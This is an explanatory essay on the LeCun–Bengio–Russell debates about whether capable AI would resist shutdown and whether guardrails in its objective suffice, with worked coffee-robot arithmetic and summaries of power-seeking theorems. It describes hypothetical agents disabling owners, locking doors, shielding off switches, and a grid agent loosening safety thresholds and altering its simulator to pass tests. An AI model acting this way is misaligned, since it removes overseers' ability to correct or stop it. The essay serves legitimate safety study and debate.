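# The LeCun–Bengio debates on AI guardrails and instrumental goals

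## Who argued with whom, when, and about what?

The LeCun–Bengio debates are a series of public disagreements between Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern artificial intelligence, over whether capable AI systems would resist human control and whether their designers could build in safeguards that work. The argument began in 2019 in the comments under a Facebook post, continued on stage in Toronto in 2023, and turned in 2026 to whether AI systems should have goals at all. In 2019, LeCun's opponent was the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued on LeCun's side. Bengio acted more as a moderator, pressing LeCun to answer Russell and then summarizing both sides' positions.

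### The participants

LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning. Nearly all current AI is based on this method, which trains neural networks with many layers. LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about the technology's risks, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview for Fortune.

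In 2019 LeCun was a professor at New York University and a vice president and chief AI scientist at Facebook, according to the host's introduction in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that he left the company, by then called Meta, in late 2025 after roughly twelve years. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and is still a professor at New York University, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). AMI Labs has $1.03 billion to spend on world models, which learn to predict what happens in the world, including the results of actions. LeCun thinks they will succeed where large language models, which learn by predicting text, fall short.

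In 2019, Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the AI institute he founded there. He still teaches at the university and advises Mila. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) describes its aim as an honest AI that can also serve as a guardrail for other systems. In LawZero's launch statement, Bengio traced the organisation to a change of scientific direction he made in 2023, after seeing how quickly private labs were advancing. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, as Daou noted in *Safety vs Innovation?* (2026). Bengio and LeCun each now lead an organisation that builds the kind of system he recommends, so neither is disinterested when he criticises the other.

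Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. By 2019 he was arguing that the textbook approach was flawed. In this approach, which he calls the "standard model", engineers build a machine to optimise a fixed objective and assume that they know that objective fully. Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York who studies animal brains, took part only in the 2019 round.

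### The vocabulary, on a coffee errand

Russell's favourite illustration is a robot that someone sends to fetch coffee, and the same errand will do for the vocabulary. Suppose the robot's builders score each trip by the minutes it takes plus a charge for every spill, and the robot picks whatever actions it predicts will keep the total low. That total is its *objective*, the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise or minimise. (Researchers call it a reward when the system maximises it and a cost when the system minimises it.)

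The robot is an *agent* because it chooses actions, such as taking the stairs or waiting for the lift, to bring about an outcome. A program that only estimated how long the trip would take would not be an agent. The distinction hardly came up in 2019, but Bengio's later proposals depend on it.

To get the coffee, the robot needs a charged battery and a clear path, and it needs to stay switched on until it returns. The score doesn't reward these things directly, but a robot with a flat battery can't deliver coffee. Such needs are *instrumental subgoals*, which an agent pursues only because they help it achieve another goal. Most are mundane and welcome, as when a robot preserves itself by avoiding a stairwell it might fall down. The worry is about subgoals that bring the robot into conflict with a person, such as staying switched on when its owner tries to turn it off halfway through the errand.

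A *guardrail* is something designers build into a system to prevent harmful actions. It can be a penalty in the system's objective, such as 30 minutes for knocking into someone. A robot with this penalty will still knock into a passer-by if doing so saves 31 minutes. A guardrail can also be a constraint, which removes the action from the robot's options no matter how much time it would save. In 2019 LeCun mostly spoke of "safeguard terms" in the objective, but by 2026 he was writing about constraints that the system must obey.

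*Value misalignment* is a gap between the objective a system pursues and what people want. The coffee robot is scored only on minutes and spills, but its owner also cares about the neighbour's flowerbed and the dog asleep in the hall, and would never have thought to list them. If the robot tramples the flowerbed to save eight seconds, it improves its score and has not malfunctioned. A guardrail would have helped only if somebody had thought of flowerbeds beforehand.

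The argument does not require the machine to have feelings, although words such as "pursue" may suggest that it does. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains that he uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand for a mechanism, much as people speak of a plant seeking sunlight. Trial-and-error training leaves a system behaving as if it were pursuing whatever the training rewarded, and that is enough to make predictions about it.

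### Where instrumental convergence comes from

The claim that very different goals lead to the same subgoals is older than the debates. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have "drives" to model and improve their own workings, protect their objectives from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He defined a drive as a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". LeCun's reply is compatible with this definition, because someone can accept everything Omohundro predicted and still hold that counteracting the drives is routine engineering.

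The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the idea its usual name and form. His instrumental convergence thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), is that some things improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first example is self-preservation. If an agent's goal extends some way into the future, being around later will often let it act to make success more likely. It therefore has a reason now to ensure that it survives, even if it places no value on its own survival.

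A parallel argument applies to an agent's goal. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal tomorrow, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it. Bostrom considers keeping the same goal more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself and so has less need to protect any one copy. The argument bears directly on LeCun's position because he gave an assurance in 2019 that people could always correct a faulty objective by adding new terms.

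Bostrom disliked the word "drive". He observed that filing a tax return is a convergent subgoal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with most other plans, yet nobody would say that people have a drive to file one. He also hedged the thesis with "many" and "likely", and limited it to agents intelligent enough to see what would help them. The thesis concerns what a capable planner has reason to do. Whether any particular machine behaves that way is an empirical question, and in 2019 there was very little evidence on it from real systems.

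The same paper contains a second thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. LeCun and Zador took a very similar position in 2019, when they wrote that intelligence supplies the means to a goal and not the goal itself. So the two sides agreed more than their tone suggested, and they disagreed mainly about what follows once somebody has supplied the goal.

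### The encounters and the state of the record

LeCun and Russell had already argued in the press. LeCun told the BBC that there would be no Terminator scenario because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger or self-preservation. Russell told Vanity Fair that this was "simply and mathematically false", since a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". LeCun took the remark as an insult and pasted the passage into the 2019 thread.

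That thread began when LeCun shared *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay he had written with Zador for Scientific American. It argued that machines lack the urge to dominate because they never had to evolve. Elliot Olds, a commenter, objected that survival and power are useful for almost any goal, and said he had never seen LeCun address the point. Russell supported Olds with a small mathematical version of the coffee errand. Bengio then asked LeCun what he thought of Russell's point, and most of the debate grew out of LeCun's reply.

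| Date | Who took part | Format | How the record survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | LeCun and Zador | Opinion essay | Text online at Scientific American |
| End of September 2019 | LeCun, Russell, Bengio and Zador, with Francesca Rossi and other commenters | Facebook comments under LeCun's link to the essay | Two copies on other websites |
| 22 June 2023 | Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark for the motion; LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell against | Munk debate before an audience in Toronto | Recording, and the organiser's page |
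| October 2023 | LeCun and Bengio | Facebook comments under another of LeCun's posts | Press report |
| February 2026 | Bengio and LeCun | Bengio's remarks at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, then written posts | Second-hand copies of the posts |

The fuller copy of the 2019 thread is a forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, whose editor fixed some typos and improved the formatting. The French website Parlons Futur made another copy, *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, which dates the exchange to the end of September. That version leaves out several speakers but includes an opening exchange about physics that the forum post lacks, so whoever compiled it did not simply copy the forum post. The two copies agree almost word for word in the central comments (Russell's coffee example, LeCun's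 list of replies, Bengio's summary), which is good reason to trust the wording.

The order of the comments is less certain, because Facebook nests replies under the comments they answer, while the forum copy runs them all together in one list. Late in the forum version, Russell dismisses "a very weak argument" of LeCun's. He seems to be answering LeCun's complaint that nobody yet had a design for an autonomous machine worth worrying about, but that complaint appears many comments earlier. So when no reply follows a remark in the copy, that is only weak evidence that the person it was aimed at had no answer.

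The 2023 debate is the best documented. Its motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", meaning a threat of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of three percentage points to LeCun and Mitchell's side. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* reported that LeCun and Bengio were arguing again on Facebook that October, after LeCun called on experts who doubt the extinction threat to speak up.

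The 2026 exchange is the least well documented. One copy of LeCun's post is in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog entry whose writer pasted the post into a chatbot conversation and published the conversation without linking to the original. In the post, LeCun rejects Bengio's advice to build systems that predict without goals, and recommends systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails. Bengio's view appears there only in LeCun's paraphrase, which is a poor guide to what Bengio said because LeCun was arguing against him.

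### The two disputed questions

Partway through the 2019 thread, Bengio summarized who was claiming what. He separated two questions that the others kept conflating. The first was whether dangerous subgoals arise in a machine when nobody has put them there, and the second was whether designers can reliably block them.

Anyone who expects disaster has to answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Zador mainly disputed the first answer. He doubted that attacking people would help a robot achieve much, since people would retaliate. LeCun also played down the first question, calling instrumental subgoals much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, but his main disagreement was over the second. He said he understood the convergence argument perfectly well and thought it relevant only to a world whose engineers were brilliant enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish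 enough to give it no safeguards. Russell regarded the first question as settled by mathematics. On the second, he saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and installing it, and wanted to change how the field builds machines.

Bengio was undecided in 2019. He thought it was unclear whether people could handle value misalignment, but reasonable to hope that they would learn to. He also suggested that the two camps might disagree less about the odds of solving the problem than about what odds are good enough. In his illustration, LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of success and Russell would not, though neither LeCun nor Zador had offered that figure. Whether such odds count as reliable depends on how bad failure would be. If it would kill eight billion people, a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure amounts to an expected loss of eight million lives.

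Bengio then raised a separate worry, that people might not use good guardrails even if they exist. He asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person, out of stupidity or greed for power, would release a dangerous system without them. Richard Mallah, another commenter, had earlier made a similar point about companies, which he said have strong reasons to start making money from AI before it is safe enough.

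## Would a machine without a survival instinct still resist being switched off?

### The argument from evolution

In their Scientific American essay, Zador and LeCun tried to explain why so many people find a machine takeover plausible. They wrote that humans descend from primates that were often violent, and that intelligence helped individual primates dominate others and reproduce. In their view, this leads people to assume that anything intelligent will want to dominate.

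Zador and LeCun think intelligence and the survival instinct are separate things that evolution happened to join. Natural selection wired the drives to survive and reproduce into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. Zador and LeCun add that intelligence and dominance don't always go together even in nature. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over females, so Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

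Alexander Turner, an AI researcher then at Oregon State University, reviewed the debate about a year later and argued that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the biology is right. If evolution is one source of self-preservation, a machine that never evolved may still have another. He also credited the essay with a good question: since people choose a machine's objective, why must that objective reward seeking power?

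Elliot Olds had already named another possible source of resistance, one that requires no instinct, in the first comment of the thread. In his example, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown because it would end the AI's earnings, and would seek power because power would help it earn more. Olds made one exception, "unless we do something special to counteract this", and LeCun later based most of his argument on that exception.

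### Russell's coffee robot, with numbers

Russell supported Olds with a Markov decision process (MDP) small enough to solve by hand. An MDP is a mathematical model of choice with states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and rewards. Solving an MDP means finding an optimal policy, a rule that picks the action with the highest expected reward in every state.

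In Russell's MDP, the robot earns a reward only by fetching the coffee. There is some probability, "however small", that a human will switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot will necessarily press the button, although nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. He thought LeCun could not answer this, because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

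Russell gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and the human switches it off before it can do so with probability p = 0.05. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.95. If it disables the human first, nobody can stop it and its expected reward is 1, so the optimal policy is to disable the human. The robot gets no reward for staying switched on, which matters only because it raises the chance of coffee from 95 per cent to 100.

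The result holds even when p is much smaller. If the human would intervene only once in 10,000 errands, the robot compares 0.9999 with 1 and still presses the button. But the result can change if pressing the button subtracts some amount c from the robot's reward for the coffee, because it takes time or drains the battery. Disabling the human now yields 1 − c and leaving the human alone still yields 1 − p, so the robot presses the button only when c is smaller than p. With p at 0.05, the robot disables the human if c is 0.02, since 0.98 is more than 0.95, but not if c is 0.10, since 0.90 is less than 0.95. With p at one in 10,000, almost any value of c would be enough to protect the human.

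So Russell's "however small" holds only if pressing the button carries no penalty and cannot backfire, and if the robot knows that the button exists and what it does. The button need not work every time. If it works half the time and otherwise does nothing, it still raises the expected reward from 0.95 to 0.975. Russell was right about the MDP he described, but his broader, earlier claim in Vanity Fair that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered" is false as a general rule. A robot that maximises expected reward will accept a risk if the steps needed to remove it would reduce expected reward by more than the risk does.

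### Zador's objection

Zador also questioned whether switching off the human is the optimal solution. Unless the robot is omnipotent, he argued, attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate and might build robots to protect themselves.

Zador's objection adds a second probability, q, that an attack on the human provokes retaliation that stops the robot. Attacking then yields 1 − q, so the robot does better by attacking only when q is smaller than p. At p = 0.05, a 10 per cent risk of retaliation is enough to deter it. His conclusion looks right for a household robot surrounded by people who could unplug it.

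Deterrence looks weaker in the cases where an off switch matters most. An owner usually decides to use the switch because something has gone wrong, and by then p may be 0.5 or 0.9 instead of 0.05. Retaliation then deters the robot only if it is at least that likely. A more capable robot would also have less to fear from retaliation, so q should fall as machines improve.

Zador argued that a very capable robot would have better options than killing, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He concluded that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are probably "close to a set of measure 0", meaning a negligible share. The arithmetic supports his narrow point that shielding the switch can be better than attacking. If the force field takes 0.01 off the robot's reward and an attack carries a 10 per cent risk of retaliation, the robot gets 0.99 by shielding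 the switch and 0.90 by attacking.

But a robot that shields its off switch is still resisting shutdown, and Russell replied that researchers like him were trying to prevent that too. Zador had shown that a robot is unlikely to kill its owner to finish its errand, but he had also described an easier and more likely method, which would leave the owner alive but unable to stop the robot, whatever it did next.

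Russell also answered with sarcasm, saying that changing the robot's circumstances to refute his MDP was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador thought his point was closer to asking for two numbers that add up to 4 and being offered 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly a natural answer. He thought people fix on the violent solution because humans often choose it. By this stage the two men were answering different questions. Russell was arguing that in some situation disabling the human is optimal, and Zador was arguing that such situations are rare.

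### Tasks that end and tasks that don't

LeCun first replied to the coffee example that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that its owner can then turn it off. This is correct for the MDP as Russell described it. After delivery there is no more reward to collect, so the robot gains nothing by protecting itself, and even the smallest penalty for doing so will deter it. But this does not help an owner who wants to stop the robot before delivery, perhaps because it is about to trample a flowerbed.

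It also doesn't help with a task that never ends. Suppose the robot has to fetch a cup every morning for 100 mornings. Each morning, there is a 5 per cent chance that the human permanently switches it off before it delivers. If the robot leaves the human alone, it will deliver about 19 cups on average. If it disables the human on the first morning, it will deliver all 100. The robot would therefore give up as many as 81 cups to disable the human, compared with at most 0.05 of a cup if it had only one to fetch.

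The longer task also weakens Zador's deterrent. The table shows the highest risk of retaliation the robot would accept, assuming retaliation is immediate and ends all deliveries.

| Chance that the human switches the robot off, per errand | Highest risk worth taking for one cup | Average deliveries in 100 mornings if the robot leaves the human alone | Highest risk worth taking for 100 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
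| 1% | 1% | 62.8 | 37% |
| 5% | 5% | 18.9 | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 99% |

Olds's stock-market AI is like the robot with the long assignment, because there is always more money to make. LeCun's reply therefore addresses Russell's example but not the one that started the thread. He seems to have seen the difference, since his next point was that only a fool would give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. This changes his argument, because he now grants that an open-ended objective is dangerous by itself and relies on designers to add safeguards.

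### Orangutans and weak drives

LeCun claimed that instrumental subgoals are weaker drives than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he asked, why do non-social animals such as orangutans not try to dominate?

The general claim is partly right. A subgoal gets its value from the goal it serves, so it can never be worth more than that goal. In the coffee MDP, the cup is worth 1 and getting the human out of the way is worth only 0.05. But a subgoal's value can come close to the goal's. Over 100 mornings, disabling the human is worth 81 of a possible 100 cups. And a weak subgoal is harmless only if something stronger opposes it. A robot rewarded only for coffee has no opposing objective, so it will act on an advantage of 0.05 just as it would on a larger one.

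The orangutan is poor evidence either way. An animal that lives alone and feeds itself has little to gain from ruling other orangutans and could get hurt trying, so a purely instrumental account would also predict that it leaves them alone. The essay mentions that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, which roughly fits that account. The example also concerns domination, whereas Russell's argument was about staying switched on. Orangutans do try to stay alive, but because evolution gave them an instinct to do so, they cannot show how a planner without that instinct would behave.

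### How probable is power-seeking?

Turner followed the 2019 exchange with some frustration, because he was still trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence. In his review he called the debate "really, really confused" and wrote that nobody had noticed the real question was about probability. Given a particular environment and people's beliefs about the objective the machine will have, how likely is it that seeking power is optimal? For anyone more worried about training, the question is how likely a machine is to learn to seek power. One MDP in which the robot attacks cannot answer these questions, and neither can Zador's impression that such cases are rare.

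*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presented the theorem that December. It cites both the essay and the thread for the view that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines as if they were people. It holds an environment fixed, varies the reward function, and counts how often each action is optimal.

Suppose a robot will end up permanently in one of three conditions: running in the kitchen, running in the hall, or switched off. A reward function gives these conditions the scores 3, 2 and 1 in one of six possible orders. A robot that maximises its average score over an unlimited future heads for whichever condition has the 3. In two of the six orders that is "switched off", and in the other four the robot avoids being switched off. If there were 100 places where the robot could stay running, and every condition had a different score, being switched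 off would have the highest score in only one of every 101 orders.

The general result follows from a swapping argument. Suppose one action opens up a set of futures that contains a relabelled copy of every future a second action offers. Each reward function that favours the second action then has a counterpart, made by swapping the rewards of matching states, that favours the first. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the first action as favour the second. Since a switched-off machine has only one future, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

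Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as, roughly, the best score an agent could obtain from there onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions. If scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Their example is the video game Pac-Man with its scoring removed. Most reward functions look nothing like the original score, but under most of them it is still optimal for the player to avoid immediate death, because the player can do more by staying alive.

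The theorem is good support for Russell's claim that a machine needs no human-like urges to avoid shutdown. But he overstated this when he told Vanity Fair that a machine given "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. The theorem holds for most reward functions, not all of them. Some favour the off state, and a designer is free to look for one.

The assumptions are strong as well:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
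- The agent follows an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do in complicated settings.
- The environment has the right symmetries, and shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.
- The main result on shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future.
- "Most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards an equal vote, although designers do not choose rewards by lottery.

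Turner and colleagues concede the last point but expect that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the requirement of optimality and extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner himself has become more sceptical about applying such theorems to real systems. He now argues that reward shapes a system's inner workings during training and does not simply become its goal. In a later post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that there is no good evidence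 that future language models will threaten humanity without anyone setting them a large-scale task. But he does worry about people turning such models into agents and giving them large projects, which is close to Olds's original example.

The counting itself can be challenged. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions send the agent there. In the kitchen-and-hall example, if "switched off" were divided into 100 kinds of sheep-counting, the robot would choose one of them in 100 orders out of every 102. Either adding harmless states is an absurdly easy cure for the danger, or a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting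 states as much the same. In that case, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states a modeller happens to draw. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, which does seem better. The theorem is most convincing where the extra options differ in ways that an agent might care about.

### Useful to have, or rational to pursue?

Another philosopher, Gallow, objects to the whole idea of instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims that Bostrom's definition conflates: that power, resources and survival would be useful to an agent if it had them, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail. Whether a pursuit is rational depends on its cost, its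 chance of success and what else the agent could do instead. The cost c and the risk q in the coffee example are simple cases of these factors.

Gallow then considers an ideally rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If the agent makes a single choice between two actions, nothing can be predicted about it, because every set of desires that favours one action has a mirror image that favours the other. In a series of choices, however, he finds that the agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that allow it more choices later.

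The last of these tendencies resembles Turner's theorem, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. He offers a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, because the safe option ends the game, so an agent with random desires is likely to play. The game is contrived, since a machine that stays safe in real life usually has more choices ahead of it. But it shows that an agent can be drawn to future options without being careful about its survival.

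Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a modest version of the convergence claim. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so only one distribution of outcomes is open to it. An agent that survives could produce much the same distribution by standing idle, and it also has other options. An agent with randomly chosen goals will therefore choose survival more often than not, and will often give something up or take a risk to secure it. This argument does not depend on how many states a modeller includes, so Dreamland weakens it less.

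Tarsney admits that most real actions open some possibilities and close others, so the idea of power may not be enough to predict which action an agent will prefer. He thinks it is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a real chance of near-absolute power. This supports part of Russell's case and part of Zador's. A capable machine with an unknown goal has some reason to stay switched on, but whether that reason outweighs the risks and drawbacks of resisting depends on the machine's goal and situation.

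Resisting shutdown also falls far short of taking over. Thorstad stresses that an argument for catastrophe must show that agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and Turner's theorem does not show this. A robot that guards its own off switch needs to control only that switch. It might also seek control over the people who could build another one, but that claim needs a separate argument.

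### What the thread answered and what it left open

Olds got a real answer after Bengio prodded LeCun to reply to Russell. LeCun did not deny that a machine with a badly chosen goal would protect itself, but he denied that capable engineers would build one without safeguards. With this answer he gave up the essay's simplest claim, that machines will not protect themselves because they never evolved. Apart from the remark about orangutans, neither LeCun nor Zador tried to defend that claim again.

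In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell answered Zador's objection as it applied to his own MDP, and he also answered the point about the force field. He did not respond to Zador's rejoinder that a solution can exist and still be unlikely. Nobody responded to LeCun's claims that the robot's drive ends with the delivery and that instrumental subgoals are weak. Olds's stock-market example would have served as a reply to the claim about delivery, but nobody brought it up again.

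LeCun raised the best unanswered objection late in the thread. Russell had said that his argument covered any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, which meant nearly all the AI of the day. LeCun replied that almost none of those systems were autonomous. Engineers train a system in advance to optimise an objective, and afterwards it carries out its task "with no regards to the objective". A photo-labelling program, for example, does not look for new ways to reduce its error rate while it labels photos. LeCun said that machines that devised new strategies to pursue an objective existed in games and simple simulations, but that nobody had a good design for one that could do so in the real world.

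This was a fair description of 2019, so Russell's MDP applied to few machines then in use, but it no longer holds. Tarsney describes "language agents", in which a user types in an objective, a language model plans how to achieve it, and software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Researchers can now test whether such systems resist being switched off, which nobody in the thread could do.

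## Would safeguards written into the objective prevent the harm?

### Brakes, laws and firmware

LeCun's main reply in 2019 was that only a fool would build Russell's coffee robot without safeguard terms in its objective. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he added that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" to leave themselves no way of adding new terms when the machine misbehaved unexpectedly. He compared Russell's argument to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but carmakers fit brakes.

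LeCun expected designers to foresee much of the harm and correct whatever they missed, and he relied more on correction. He accepted that they would make mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars without seat belts.

LeCun also thought that people had thousands of years of practice at building such safeguards. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws that punish theft give people a reason not to steal even when they want to. In LeCun's terms, the law adds to a person's objective, and "don't steal" becomes an instrumental subgoal. Societies restrain companies and governments similarly, although LeCun admitted that this occasionally fails and called such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. He expected machines to be much easier to correct, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, while parents and lawmakers can only influence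 a person from outside. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it good behaviour without reprogramming it.

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, shared his optimism. She thought it would be odd to build a robot that could kill people without also giving it priorities, such as valuing a human life above coffee. She called value alignment a research challenge, but expected a combination of machine learning and symbolic reasoning (explicit rules and logic) to bring a solution closer. Richard Mallah replied that Russell wanted aligned machines too, but that there were "too many caveats to explicitly add each to an objective function".

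### The door that nobody listed

The coffee robot shows what Mallah meant. Suppose its owner is again 5 per cent likely to switch it off before delivery, and the designer adds a penalty, K, for disabling the owner. The robot's expected reward is 1 − K if it disables the owner and 0.95 if it doesn't, so any K above 0.05 protects the owner. LeCun was right that a simple term can stop the robot from disabling its owner.

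But the robot could also lock the kitchen door. The owner is unharmed and can't reach the switch, and the penalty doesn't apply.

| What the robot does | Expected reward with no safeguard | Expected reward with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the owner free to intervene | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disables the owner | 1 | −9 |
| Locks the door | 1 | 1 |

Neither raising K to a million nor adding a constraint that forbids the robot to disable people would change the bottom row. The designer can add a term for doors, but the robot might then set off before its owner wakes up, or hide the remote control.

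Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this pattern. In its example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy, then find it planning to give them heroin. When they penalise heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise all the drugs they can think of, it starts looking for a new one. The article predicts this only when a system searches for whatever achieves its goal, in a setting too complicated for anyone to list the alternatives. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer can rule out the centre square because there are only eight others to check. A researcher who replied beneath the article thought that sensible engineers would never build a maximiser with ad hoc penalties attached, because the design looks "totally doomed". That may be so, but LeCun was recommending something close to it in 2019, an objective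 with safeguard terms added.

Even a penalty for the right act has to be large enough to deter it. A robot with 100 mornings of coffee ahead of it gains about 81 cups by disabling its owner on the first day, so K would have to be larger than that. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulation, where an agent receives one reward for its own task and another for serving a supervisor who interrupts it. If the reward for serving the supervisor is less than about 0.82 times the reward for the task, the agent does better by switching the supervisor off. A designer who makes the task more rewarding therefore has to strengthen the safeguard as well.

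The designer could also remove the robot's reason for avoiding the switch by giving it, whenever someone switches it off, exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on. Locking the door would then gain it nothing. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that this balance is delicate. If avoiding the switch brings even a trivial benefit, perhaps because a closed door keeps the battery warm, the robot will avoid the switch. If the reward for being switched off is too large, the robot will prefer being off to doing its job. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves more generally that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

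### Can training replace the list?

LeCun's trainable objective is a better answer to Mallah, because nobody has to write out every caveat. A person might correct the robot over a few doors and flowerbeds and hope that it learns in general what people object to. Bengio also liked this idea, and thought that learned values might handle unforeseen cases better than hard rules.

Training can still go wrong because people tend to reward useful steps as well as results, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even slightly confusing the two can be disastrous. In its example, reaching the goal brings a large reward, M, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective also gives M/20 for waiting at a stage useful only on the way to the goal, the agent scores better on average by staying there for ever. Similarly, a robot rewarded for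 keeping its battery charged might never leave the charger.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a broader case that covers both learned and hand-written objectives. They concede that designers can usually patch a failure once they know about it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They imagine a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns its reward by reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

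They also prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. The objective must describe more than one safe outcome, because the agent needs another to aim for if the first turns out to be impossible. In the grid example, they estimate that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the agent might need millions or billions of them.

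The proof assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives the agent no information about the others. In a second version, similar outcomes are grouped and share a value, but the agent still can't generalise from one group to another. This seems too pessimistic, since someone who understands why locking a person out of the kitchen is wrong also has some idea why hiding the remote control is wrong. Marklund and colleagues leave fuller forms of generalisation to later work. Their result also concerns a fixed objective, whereas LeCun planned to keep changing the objective.

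### Objectives that people had already got wrong

Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied. He blamed the standard model. One of his examples was photo labelling, where engineers minimise the total number of errors as if all errors were equally bad. In 2015 Google's software labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, and a friend as gorillas. That counted as one error, but it did far more harm than mistaking a muffin for a scone.

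LeCun and Russell argued most over the example of Facebook. LeCun, who worked there, raised it to show that people can change an objective quickly once problems appear. He said that Facebook had stopped maximising click-throughs (how often users click on what they see) several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because Facebook had changed the objective after putting the wrong one into a system that reached billions of people for hours a day. He was glad that the company could reset it, but assumed that the new version was also optimising something fixed. He added that nobody could switch the system off, because it belonged to a corporation that was maximising profit.

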